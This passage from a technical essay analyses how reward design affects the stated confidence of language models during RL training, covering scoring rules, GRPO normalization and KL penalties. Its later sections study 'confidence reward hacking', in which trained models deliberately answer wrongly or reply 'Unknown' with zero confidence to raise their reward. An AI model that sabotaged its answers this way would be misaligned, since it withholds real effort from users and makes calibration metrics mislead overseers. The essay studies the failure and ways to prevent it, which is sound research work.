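Multiplying the score by k multiplies its curvature by k, so the error becomes h′(p)/(k·G″(p)). A trainer can make the error as small as she likes, but no finite k makes it zero while h′ is positive. Only the weight of the score relative to the bonus matters. A large k also reduces the relative weight of everything else in the reward, including things the trainer wants.

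Someone who knows about the bonus can correct much of the distortion. With the Brier score, she reads a report of 0.75 as 0.70. But she can't recover the true probability from a report of 1, because the agent reports 1 whenever that probability is 0.95 or more.

When the true probability is 0.70, training with limited data under the Brier score with the bonus leaves the report somewhere in a band around 0.75, not 0.70. A defender of proper scores might point out that the incentive to report 0.75 instead of 0.70 is too small to have much effect on a learner. It is indeed small, since the higher report earns only 0.0025 more on average, and it takes roughly 1,300 similar events for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. But the incentive to return from 0.80 to 0.75 is equally small, so reports can drift above 0.75 as easily as below it.

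Other stakes can also favour honesty. McCarthy suggested in his letter that society may work better than the theory predicts because people want to do what others expect of them, apart from any direct reward. If a forecaster incurs a private penalty of c(p − q)² for misstating her belief, the curvature increases by 2c. With c = 1, the same bonus would move her Brier-scored report by 0.025 instead of 0.05.

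### Side payments in language-model training

Many trainers accidentally reward models for sounding confident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of the same answer and attached a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad, which means that h′ in the formula was positive.

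Leng and colleagues found that models stated mostly high confidences on CommonsenseQA after RLHF, whereas the same models had used more of the scale before it. They retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Training Llama3-8B with this reward model instead of the original lowered its ECE on grade-school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points, which is good evidence that the original reward model was causing some of the overconfidence.

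More recent reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the reward models tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were stated with uncertainty. Adding expressions of uncertainty to the correct answers lowered the models' accuracy at picking them by 22.6% on average. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) deliberately adds such a bias to its training reward, to imitate human raters who reward confident-sounding answers. The reward includes a bonus, capped at 0.5, for words such as "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt".

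These experiments show that rewards can include a bonus for confidence, but not that the bonus overwhelms a proper score, because ordinary RLHF has no proper score in its reward. With G″ = 0, nothing opposes the bonus, so the best report is the highest one available. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives a fairer comparison. It trains three small models with rewards that range from favouring overconfidence to favouring underconfidence. The models' average overconfidence mostly followed that order, with an exception on one dataset where a model often produced badly formatted output. So the choice of reward did affect the reports. But Qwen2.5-3B was well calibrated when trained with a reward based on the Brier score and with a Brier–log hybrid, as someone who trusts proper scores would expect.

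The KL penalty adds a less obvious incentive besides the score. Many training programs use this penalty to keep a model's outputs close to those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) omits it because it makes the model trade forecast quality against closeness to the reference. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly point out that adding a regularization term makes a proper score improper, even when the report doesn't influence the event.

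Let r(p) be the frequency with which the reference model makes report p, and let β be the weight of the penalty. For a question with true probability q, the best trade-off between score and penalty is to make each report p with a frequency proportional to r(p)·exp(S(p, q)/β). The most common report is then the one that maximizes S(p, q) + β ln r(p), so the penalty acts as a side payment h(p) = β ln r(p). If the reference model is overconfident, this side payment rewards overconfident reports.

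How much this matters depends heavily on β. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the reference model reports 0.9 twice as often as 0.7. With the Brier score and β = 0.1, the trained model would still report 0.9 about 1.3 times as often as 0.7. With β = 0.001, it would practically never report 0.9. Bereket and Leskovec used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 in their gene experiment, and the models trained with the three alternative updates were still well calibrated. An added term can therefore make the reward improper but have too small an effect to notice.

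### When the gain comes from a decision

The formula assumes that the side payment changes smoothly with the report, but many real stakes depend on whether the report crosses a threshold. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is too high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

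Suppose the mayor's threshold is 0.5 and the kickback is worth 0.01 on the Brier scale. A forecaster who believes 0.42 loses about 0.08² = 0.0064 in expected score by reporting just over 0.5, which is less than the kickback, so the forecaster gains by lying. The same is true of every belief between 0.4 and 0.5. The small kickback moves some reports by almost 0.1, and the mayor can't correct for this because all these beliefs produce the same report.

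Increasing the weight k of the score also works less well here. The agent gains by misreporting when k(p − q)² is less than the kickback b, so the range of affected beliefs has width √(b/k). Raising k from 1 to 10 narrows the range from 0.1 to about 0.03, and narrowing it to 0.01 takes k = 100. Boutilier proves a general bound of this kind, with the square root of the ratio of the stake to the curvature. Since misreports matter to the mayor only if they change her decision, he recommends putting the curvature near her thresholds, where a lie would do the most harm.

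Boutilier also proves that fully restoring properness requires the client to pay a proper score minus exactly what the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor therefore has to know the size of the kickback. She can weaken the incentive to misreport by keeping her threshold secret, but a forecaster who can guess it well enough will still do so.

A trainer is often in a better position than the mayor, because she can see the code that computes the reward. One method from Leng and colleagues removes the stated confidence before the reward model scores the answer, which eliminates the bonus without anyone having to measure it. The method then adds a term that favours high confidence for answers that score above a running average and low confidence for the rest. It reduced calibration error compared with ordinary RLHF. But removing the bonus helps only to the extent that the remaining reward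 is proper, and the new term is linear in the stated confidence, so the best confidence is always 0 or 1, as with the linear score.

A forecaster who can influence the event gains by making it easier to predict. This stake comes from the scoring rule itself, so no one can delete it from the code. Oesterheld and colleagues bound the resulting error by a ratio like the one above, in which the strength of her influence times the slope of G is divided by the curvature of G.

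### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept all the algebra above and still disagree about how large the other influences are in practice and whether trainers can remove them. Experiments and further derivations can answer most of the questions on which they differ:

- With the reward held fixed, does the average update aim at the true probability, and which steps in the training program move it elsewhere?
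- When one reward covers both the answer and the confidence, does a model learn to give worse answers because their confidence is easier to get right?
- If a model can't express the true probability for every question, how good is the report it settles on?
- Do limits on the size of the penalty, or an agent's attitude to risk, move reports far enough to mislead someone who relies on them?
- Do reporters remain accurate when their reward depends on one another's reports, as in a contest with one prize?
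- How far does a report drift when it changes the outcome, and can a different training method keep it accurate?
- Does the number that a model states after training match the probability that its other behaviour or its internal activations imply?

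## Whether the training update aims at the true probability

A proper score sets the reward for each report, but training programs differ in how they turn those rewards into changes to the model's parameters. One common step in that calculation is enough to make the model report near certainty about almost everything.

### Four estimates of the advantage

A policy gradient can estimate an output's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the model's usual output, by comparing its reward with a baseline. Bereket and Leskovec compared four ways to estimate the advantage. In the table, r is the output's reward, and the group is the outputs the model sampled for the same prompt. RLOO stands for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", and REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient.

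| Method | Advantage | Average direction of the update |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | r − a second network's prediction of the reward | Correct |
| RLOO | r − mean reward of the other outputs in the group | Correct |
| GRPO without group normalization | r − mean reward of the group | Correct, with a smaller step |
| GRPO | (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant) | Generally wrong for uncertain events |

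Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the direction of the average update. Adding the same amount to every advantage has no effect on average, because the frequencies of a model's reports add up to one and so can't all rise at once. GRPO's group mean includes the output's own reward, which multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G in a group of G outputs, or by 3/4 in a group of four. Ye and colleagues prove that this changes only the size of the average update, for any number of possible outcomes and any group of at least two.

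Dividing by the standard deviation, by contrast, can make training favour an overconfident report. Suppose a group has only two outputs, which forecast the same event at 0.7 and 0.9, and the true probability is 0.7. The Brier score of the 0.9 forecast is higher by 0.08 if the event happens and lower by 0.32 if it doesn't, so the 0.7 forecast scores better on average. After the division, however, the two advantages are +1 and −1, no matter how far apart the scores were. The 0.9 forecast gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training favours it.

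### What the normalized update aims at

In larger groups the division doesn't reduce every score to a win or a loss, but it still changes how much each outcome counts. Let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the scores of the model's reports when outcome k occurs, and let ε be the small constant that prevents division by zero. Ye and colleagues show that, when groups are large, the reports move on average as if outcome k had the probability

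q̃(k) = [q(k)/(σ(k) + ε)] ÷ Σⱼ [q(j)/(σ(j) + ε)]

instead of q(k). An outcome counts for less if the scores vary widely when it occurs. When most reports are above 0.5, the scores vary more if the event fails to happen. The division therefore takes weight away from the very outcome that penalizes overconfidence.

In the earlier example, a model reports 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often on events with a true probability of 0.7. The standard deviation of its Brier scores is 0.100 when the event happens and 0.229 when it doesn't, which puts the normalized update's target at 0.84. The three reports get average advantages of −0.59, +0.22 and +0.36, so the normalized update favours 0.9, whereas the plain update favoured 0.7.

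The target depends on the reports the model currently makes, and it moves as they move. For reports close to some value p, a short calculation shows where this leads. Setting q to 1 and then to 0 in the slope formula G″(p)(q − p) gives the slopes of the two scores: G″(p)(1 − p) if the event happens and −G″(p)·p if it doesn't. If the reports have a small standard deviation s, their scores therefore have standard deviations of about

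σ₁ = G″(p)·(1 − p)·s and σ₀ = G″(p)·p·s.

The curvature and s cancel in the ratio σ₀/σ₁, which is p/(1 − p). With a negligible ε, the target formula becomes

q̃/(1 − q̃) = [q/(1 − q)] × [p/(1 − p)].

The odds of the target equal the odds of the true probability, q, times the odds of the current report. If q is 0.7 and the reports are near 0.7, the target is 0.845. Once the reports are near 0.845, the target is 0.927, then 0.967, then 0.986. Real training moves the reports more gradually, but the target stays above them, so they keep rising toward 1. If q is below 0.5, the reports fall toward 0. If q is exactly 0.5, the target equals the current report, so the update doesn't move the reports toward 0.5.

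This holds for any smooth proper rule because the curvature cancels. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compares five proper rules that are sensitive in different probability ranges, including one that emphasizes low probabilities and one that concentrates on reports near 0.5. Group normalization would erase those differences when reports are closely spaced. The average normalized advantage then has slope (2q − 1)/s at every p, which is the slope of the linear score divided by s. The linear score is improper, and it led the weather forecaster to claim that rain was certain.

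The distortion is small if the reports are spread evenly over the whole scale, because the two standard deviations are equal by symmetry. Bereket and Leskovec confirmed this in a simulation with a true probability of 0.7 and groups of 1,000. With evenly spread reports, the normalized advantages were close to the true ones. When the reports were concentrated around 0.7, the normalized advantages were biased towards reports that were too high, and the bias grew as the reports became more extreme. They found the same pattern with the log and Brier scores and conjectured that it holds for strictly proper rules in general.

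The distortion also requires all the reports in a group to be scored against the same outcome, as they are when a model forecasts an event. A model that answers a question several times and gives a probability that each answer is right is less affected if some answers are right and others wrong, because the scores of both are then divided by the same standard deviation. The distortion returns if the answers are all right or all wrong.

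### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec first used a task with known probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own randomly drawn rate of "yes" outcomes. In place of a language model, they trained a table of adjustable frequencies for 99 possible reports, from 0.01 to 0.99, with the log score as the reward. After training with standard GRPO, the model reported 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category with a rate below 0.5, as the calculation above predicts. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for RLOO and for GRPO without normalization, and 0.005 for PPO. The ECE was this large because the model assigned 99% probability to the likelier outcome, which occurred 75.1% of the time, a gap of 23.9 points.

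The second task was the gene prediction with Qwen3-4B. It was based on a real experiment that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to suppress about 2,000 genes. The model read the name of a suppressed gene and a list of marker genes, then gave a probability from 1% to 99%.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without group normalization | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
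| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The reward on held-out questions began to fall early in the GRPO run, so a trainer who tracked it could have noticed the problem, while one who tracked only accuracy would have missed it. Bereket and Leskovec deliberately used a late version of that model, with an ECE of 0.292, to see where training would lead. A trainer who stopped at the best held-out reward would probably have ended up with a better-calibrated model.

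They also tested ratio clipping as a source of bias. Programs often make several updates from one batch of outputs, and PPO limits how far these can go by clipping the ratio of an output token's new probability to its old one. This is separate from clipping the reward, but in principle it also biases the update. On the synthetic task, the ECE was 0.008 or less for the three methods without normalization, even with a very tight limit of 0.001. For standard GRPO with the same limit, it was 0.239. The CRISPR models also used ratio clipping, and three of the four were well calibrated. A biased update can therefore be harmless, and finding out which biases matter takes a calculation or an experiment.

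### Events with several outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the division can also make a forecast less confident. Suppose three candidates have a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of winning. The model's reports are close to these but vary in the leader's probability, with the rest split equally between the rivals. Under the Brier score, the scores vary 1.5 times as much when the leader wins as when a rival does. The formula gives the leader a target of 31% and each rival 35%, so the update would lower a correct forecast for the leader. The normalized update again moves the forecast toward the more common result, which here is that the leader loses.

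Ye and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or move probability between outcomes. They prove that it sharpens the forecast if the more likely outcomes have the smaller standard deviations. They also tested the division on AlphaBet, their news-reading forecasting agent. They trained two versions with the Brier score and two with the log score, and the versions in each pair differed only in whether the program divided by the standard deviation. The table gives results after 39 training steps, with each Brier penalty calculated by adding the squared errors for all outcomes.

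| Reward | Division | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Unreadable forecasts (of 3,188) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Unreadable forecasts, which received the worst possible score, account for about half of the gap in Brier penalty between the two agents trained with the Brier reward, but none of the gap between the two trained with the log reward. The agent trained with the log reward and the division did worse than before training, when its penalty was 0.731. The agents in each pair didn't differ significantly in how often the outcome they rated most likely happened. Most of the damage was to calibration, in the form of overconfidence, even though 190 of the 230 test events had more than two outcomes.

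The proof does not fully cover the experiment. It assumes that every report in a group rests on the same evidence, but the agent's searches could return different articles each time. It also gives only the direction of the next step, not where training ends, because the target keeps changing with the reports.

People who think a proper score is enough can cite these results, because removing one division fixed most of the problem without changing the reward, model or data. Forecasting researchers such as Turtel and colleagues had already left that division out. A skeptic could reply that the faulty version was the standard one, and that a trainer could not have found the fault by studying the scoring rule.

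### Noisy outcomes and damaged reasoning

An update that is right on average can still fail if single outcomes are too noisy. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to state, at any point in an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding it with the Brier score against the actual result made its calibration worse. They attribute this to the noise in a single result, which pulls the model toward whatever happened, and to damage to the reasoning the model writes before its forecast.

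To reduce the noise, they replaced the result of the game with the win rate of teams in similar past situations. This can work because, if the true rate is q, the Brier score of a report p averages −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), and the last term doesn't depend on the report. Scoring p against q therefore preserves the ranking of reports by average score and removes the luck. In the earlier comparison of reports of 0.7 and 0.6, it took about 340 events for the honest report's advantage to stand out. Against a rate of 0.7, the honest report scores 0.01 higher every time. Group normalization would also do no harm here, because all the reports for a situation are scored against the same fixed target, and dividing their scores by a common number doesn't change which report scores highest.

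With this reward, the model matched the betting market's calibration when it gave its forecast without reasoning first. But the method needs many comparable past cases, which most elections lack, unlike football. The reports also can't be expected to be more accurate than the rates, a limit they share with constructed confidence labels. A simple table-based estimator reached the same Brier score as the model, so the result doesn't show that the model learned anything a table couldn't provide. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining lead to live information about the game.

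The damage to the reasoning has a different cause, which is that RLOO and GRPO give every token in an output the same advantage. A lucky forecast therefore also reinforces the argument before it, even if that argument was bad. Singh and colleagues found that ordinary training made the model's reasoning incoherent. When they masked the gradient so that training changed only how the model stated its forecast, the forecast still followed from the model's reasoning. A less drastic option is to give each part of the output its own advantage. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for reasoning and stated confidence, and reports ECE and accuracy on par with RLCR, which rewards a correct answer and a good Brier score together.

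Masking would hurt an agent like AlphaBet, which has to learn what to search for. Ye and colleagues apply the advantage to everything the agent writes, including its searches. Good calibration also isn't evidence of good reasoning. Bereket and Leskovec warn that their CRISPR models' calibrated predictions don't necessarily mean that the models' written reasoning treats uncertainty rigorously.

### The pull of the model's initial reports

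With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal frequency of a report p is, as before, proportional to r(p)·exp(S(p, q)/β), where r(p) is its frequency in the initial model. Under the Brier score, the part of the exponential that depends on p is

exp(−(p − q)²/β).

This is a bell curve centred on q with variance β/2. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the initial distribution of reports by this curve. For other smooth rules the variance is roughly β/G″(q), so the same penalty weight has less effect under the log score.

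Suppose the model's initial reports also follow a bell curve, centred on 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true probability is 0.7. The product of the two curves is a bell curve centred between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Penalty weight β | Standard deviation of the curve around 0.7 | Centre of the trained reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.73 |
| 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.89 |

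At a weight of 0.005, the penalty cancels half of the correction that the score would otherwise produce. More data wouldn't help, because these frequencies are optimal for that reward. The penalty would have less effect if the initial reports were more spread out. Under the log score the curve is narrower still, which helps explain why a penalty with a weight of 0.001 did no visible harm in Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment. Ye and colleagues used no KL penalty for AlphaBet, but used a weight of 0.005 when they retrained OpenForecaster, an earlier method, for comparison. These calculations treat the report as the model's whole output, while actual penalties usually also cover the reasoning before it.

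If the initial frequency of a report is zero, multiplying it by any curve leaves it at zero. Even without a penalty, a policy gradient has the same problem with reports that the model never samples. In a model with one adjustable parameter per report, like the one in the synthetic task, subtracting the mean makes the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the parameter for an unsampled report doesn't change. A language model rarely gives any report a frequency of exactly zero, but one in a million is practically the same in a run that samples a hundred thousand outputs. Because a language model's reports share parameters, reinforcing "0.72" may also make "0.71" more likely, but this isn't guaranteed.

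Noise makes the problem worse, because a run of unlucky outcomes early in training can make the honest report so unlikely that the model seldom samples it again. The scoring rule would reward the honest report if the model made it, so this is arguably a failure of exploration. The trainer still has to provide that exploration, for example by starting from a model that reports probabilities across the whole scale.

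### An improper reward with the right update

A model can also report probabilities without writing them as text. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe small models that route legal documents by assigning a probability to each possible destination. They discuss a training scheme from another developer's open-source code. The program samples option a with its current probability pₐ and gives a reward of cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the average REINFORCE update is

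Σₐ pₐ·(cₐ − pₐ)·∇log pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ)·∇pₐ = −½·∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The first step uses the identity pₐ·∇log pₐ = ∇pₐ. The result is half the gradient of the Brier score on its original scale. For a yes/no event with true probability q, the average slope with respect to p is 2(q − p). This is zero only at p = q, so the update aims at the true probability.

The reward itself isn't proper, however. An agent that samples its options this way and reports p receives an average reward of (q − p)(2p − 1). With q = 0.7, this is highest at p = 0.6, while an honest report of 0.7 gives an average of zero. The update still aims at 0.7 because it treats the pₐ in the reward as a fixed number.

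This example supports the doubters' claim that nobody can predict a trained model's reports from the reward alone. It also suggests a version of the opposing view that still holds despite the problems with group normalization, in which the average update has to match the slope of a proper score, whatever the reward looks like. If the reward were cₐ, the average update would follow the linear score, and Antunes and colleagues expect a model trained that way to be overconfident.

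When the trainer knows the right option, Antunes and colleagues prefer to differentiate the proper score directly, because this has the same optimum and avoids sampling noise. Sampling is useful when the trainer learns only about the option the model chose. For example, an office that sends a letter to one department may learn whether that choice was right, but not which other department should have received it.

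## Whether an agent will answer wrongly to look well calibrated

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model that states its confidence in its own answer can influence the event it is forecasting, which is whether that answer is right. It can give an absurd answer that is sure to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which is then perfectly accurate. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for cases where a model deliberately answers wrongly, or declines to answer, and states a low confidence because this gets a higher reward than an honest attempt.

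When the score is the whole reward, a model can expect to score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong, and stating 0%, than by giving an answer it is unsure of. If its best answer has a 30% chance of being right and it states 30%, its expected score is −0.21 under the Brier score and −0.611 under the log score. If it instead answers "banana" to a question about a date and states 0%, it scores 0 under both rules, which is the maximum. Even an answer with a 99% chance of being right has an expected Brier score of about −0.01 when the model states 99%.

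Training can produce this behaviour even if the model doesn't plan it. If the model occasionally writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, that output scores above the average for the question, so a policy gradient makes it more common.

### Adding a point for a right answer

RLCR, the method from Damani and colleagues, adds one point to the Brier score for a right answer. In the example, an honest attempt earns 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 if right and −0.09 if wrong, for an average of 0.09. The sure error still earns 0, so the attempt is better. But if the trainer doubles the weight of the Brier score, the attempt earns 0.02 if right and −0.18 if wrong, for an average of −0.12, and the sure error is better again.

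The table gives the expected reward of an honest attempt for several chances of being right. An answer that is certain to be wrong, reported with a confidence of 0, earns 0 in every column, so it earns more than an honest attempt wherever the entry is negative.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Log alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
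| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.325 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.225 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.311 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.193 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.089 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.325 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.575 |

Damani and colleagues prove two properties of the RLCR reward. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. Among answers with such accurate confidences, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. The first property holds because the extra point doesn't depend on the confidence. For the second, let q be the chance of being right. The expected reward of an honest attempt is

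q − q(1 − q) = q²,

which rises with q.

The log score doesn't have the second property. At a low confidence p, any proper score gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one, and the bonus for correctness has to make up the difference. Under the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds one point. Under the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 4.6 at a confidence of 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%, and grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus can cover it at every confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore extend their theorem only to bounded proper scores, with a large enough bonus.

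A large bonus for right answers can still make the problem negligible in practice. If a right answer added ten points to the log score, an agent would expect to score higher with an answer it knew was wrong only when its best answer had less than about a 0.012% chance of being right.

The theorem also compares only attempts with accurate confidences, and a model's confidences may be inaccurate early in training. Under correctness plus Brier, an attempt with confidence p and probability q of being correct has an expected reward of p(2q − p), which is negative when p is more than twice q. A model that reports 90% confidence when its chance of being correct is 30% averages −0.27, so it would do better by giving up. It would do better still by lowering its confidence to 30%, but it has to learn this during training. The models in Damani and colleagues' own experiments evidently did learn it,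 since RLCR barely reduced accuracy.

### Which rewards remove the incentive

Tan and colleagues work out the general case, in which the bonus for a right answer may itself depend on the stated confidence. Write R(p, 1) for the total reward when the answer is right and R(p, 0) for the total reward when it is wrong. The expected reward of an honest attempt is then

V(q) = q·R(q, 1) + (1 − q)·R(q, 0).

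They prove that neither misreporting nor spoiling an answer can raise the expected reward exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The pair is proper. For smooth rewards, this means that R(p, 1) has slope (1 − p)·V″(p) and R(p, 0) has slope −p·V″(p), with V″ never negative.
2. At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If V″ is positive everywhere, honest reporting and full effort are strictly better than the alternatives.

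Because of the first condition, the second needs to cover only the lowest confidence. As the stated confidence rises, the reward for a right answer can't fall and the reward for a wrong one can't rise, so the gap between them, R(q, 1) − R(q, 0), never decreases. This gap is also the slope of V. If it is not negative at the lowest confidence, V never falls as the model becomes more likely to be right.

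Correctness plus Brier only just avoids rewarding deliberate errors, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. With the Brier score doubled, a right answer earns −1 at that confidence and a wrong one earns 0. V, the expected reward for an agent that honestly reports its probability q of being right, then falls from 0 at q = 0 to −0.125 at q = 0.25 and climbs back to 0 at q = 0.5. Between q = 0 and this break-even point, the agent gets more reward on average by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. For correctness plus log, the break-even point is about q = 0.648.

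In general, if the Brier score has a weight k above 1, the break-even point is a 1 − 1/k chance of being right. Below that point, the model expects a higher reward from giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. This complicates the earlier remedy for side payments, which was to multiply the score by a large number. If the trainer multiplies the Brier score by ten but leaves the correctness bonus at one point, the model does better by answering wrongly on every question it has less than a 90% chance of getting right. The trainer therefore has to raise the bonus along with the score.

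A model could also spoil its answers only some of the time, which would lower its chance of being right from q to any smaller number. But V is convex, so its maximum over the range from 0 to q is at either 0 or q. A model with this incentive would therefore answer some questions as well as it can and make sure it gets the others wrong.

### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards on two mathematics datasets and two versions of HotpotQA. They left out group normalization, so the bias it causes can't explain their results. HotpotQA-Modified omits two source paragraphs at random, which makes a question hard if the answer depends on them. The table gives the percentage of right answers after training.

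| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + log | 27.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
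| Brier alone or log alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With a proper score as the only reward, the model answered at most 0.03% of questions correctly on any part of any dataset. By the end of some runs with hackable rewards, it was writing responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On HotpotQA-Modified, training with either of the two rewards whose break-even points are above zero lost a larger share of right answers on harder questions, as the theory predicts. Compared with correctness-only training, the doubled Brier score led the model to lose 16% of its right answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. With the log score, which has the higher break-even point, it lost 68%, 85% and 90%. In percentage points, the log score's largest loss was on easy questions, but only because the model had more right answers to lose there.

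The other datasets match the theory less closely. On DeepMath, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, even though the model should have gained from attempting the questions it was likely to get right. Once most outputs are "Unknown", the model may sample too few real attempts for a policy gradient to reinforce them. On BigMath, the doubled Brier score barely reduced accuracy, even on hard questions that the model got right only a third of the time. Perhaps it nearly always solved some of these and nearly always failed the others, in which case answering "Unknown" to the others would hardly affect accuracy. The break-even point identifies the best policy for each question, but it doesn't predict how far a training run will move towards that policy.

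Tan and colleagues also tested a safer version of the log score. They gave it a weight of about 0.19 and set the lowest confidence the model could report at about 0.5%. At that confidence, a right answer earned 0 and a wrong one slightly less, so the second condition held for every allowed report. Accuracy matched that of correctness-only training on all four datasets. The log score is therefore not ruled out by being unbounded, provided the trainer limits the range of reports and chooses a weight that suits that range.

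The usual measurements can easily miss this failure. A model that always says "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 has an expected calibration error of 0 and a perfect Brier score. Average accuracy reveals a total collapse, but Tan and colleagues point out that it can rise during training while the model abandons some hard questions. A better check is to compare accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a run rewarded only for correctness.

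### Paying for abstention

Giving up isn't always bad, since a user may prefer "I don't know" to an answer that is probably wrong. Training for correctness alone has the opposite fault, because it never rewards abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini therefore has slightly higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

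Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with chance q of being right then has an expected reward of

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

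This is positive when q exceeds t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −0.51 on the results above and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04. A wrong answer never scores more than an abstention, so a model cannot raise its score by deliberately answering wrongly instead of abstaining.

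A model that knows the penalty for a wrong answer can still misjudge its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how answers would be scored. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative average scores, which is worse than if they had abstained every time.

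Kalai and colleagues designed the scheme for evaluating models, and it doesn't ask for a stated confidence. To turn it into a reward for confidences, imagine putting the question to the model at every threshold at once. A stated confidence of p means that the model answers wherever t is below p and abstains elsewhere. If w(t) is the weight given to threshold t, the rewards are

R(p, 1) = ∫₀ᵖ w(t) dt
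R(p, 0) = −∫₀ᵖ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

Raising the report slightly adds the thresholds near p, so the slope of the expected reward is

w(p)·[q − (1 − q)·p/(1 − p)] = w(p)·(q − p)/(1 − p).

Where w is positive, this slope is positive below q and negative above it, so the honest report is best and the reward is strictly proper. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0, so the second condition holds too. This construction adds up many yes-or-no decisions, as Schervish's crowd of traders does, but here each decision is whether to answer. Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth reward satisfying their two conditions has this form, apart from added constants, where the constant for right answers is at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

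Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives a reward of 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is exactly the correctness-plus-Brier reward. Equal weights give p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. The metric in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* also adds up the results of answering or abstaining across thresholds, and it penalizes overconfidence far more than underconfidence. With equal weights and a 70% chance of being right, reporting 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while reporting 50% lowers it by 0.047.

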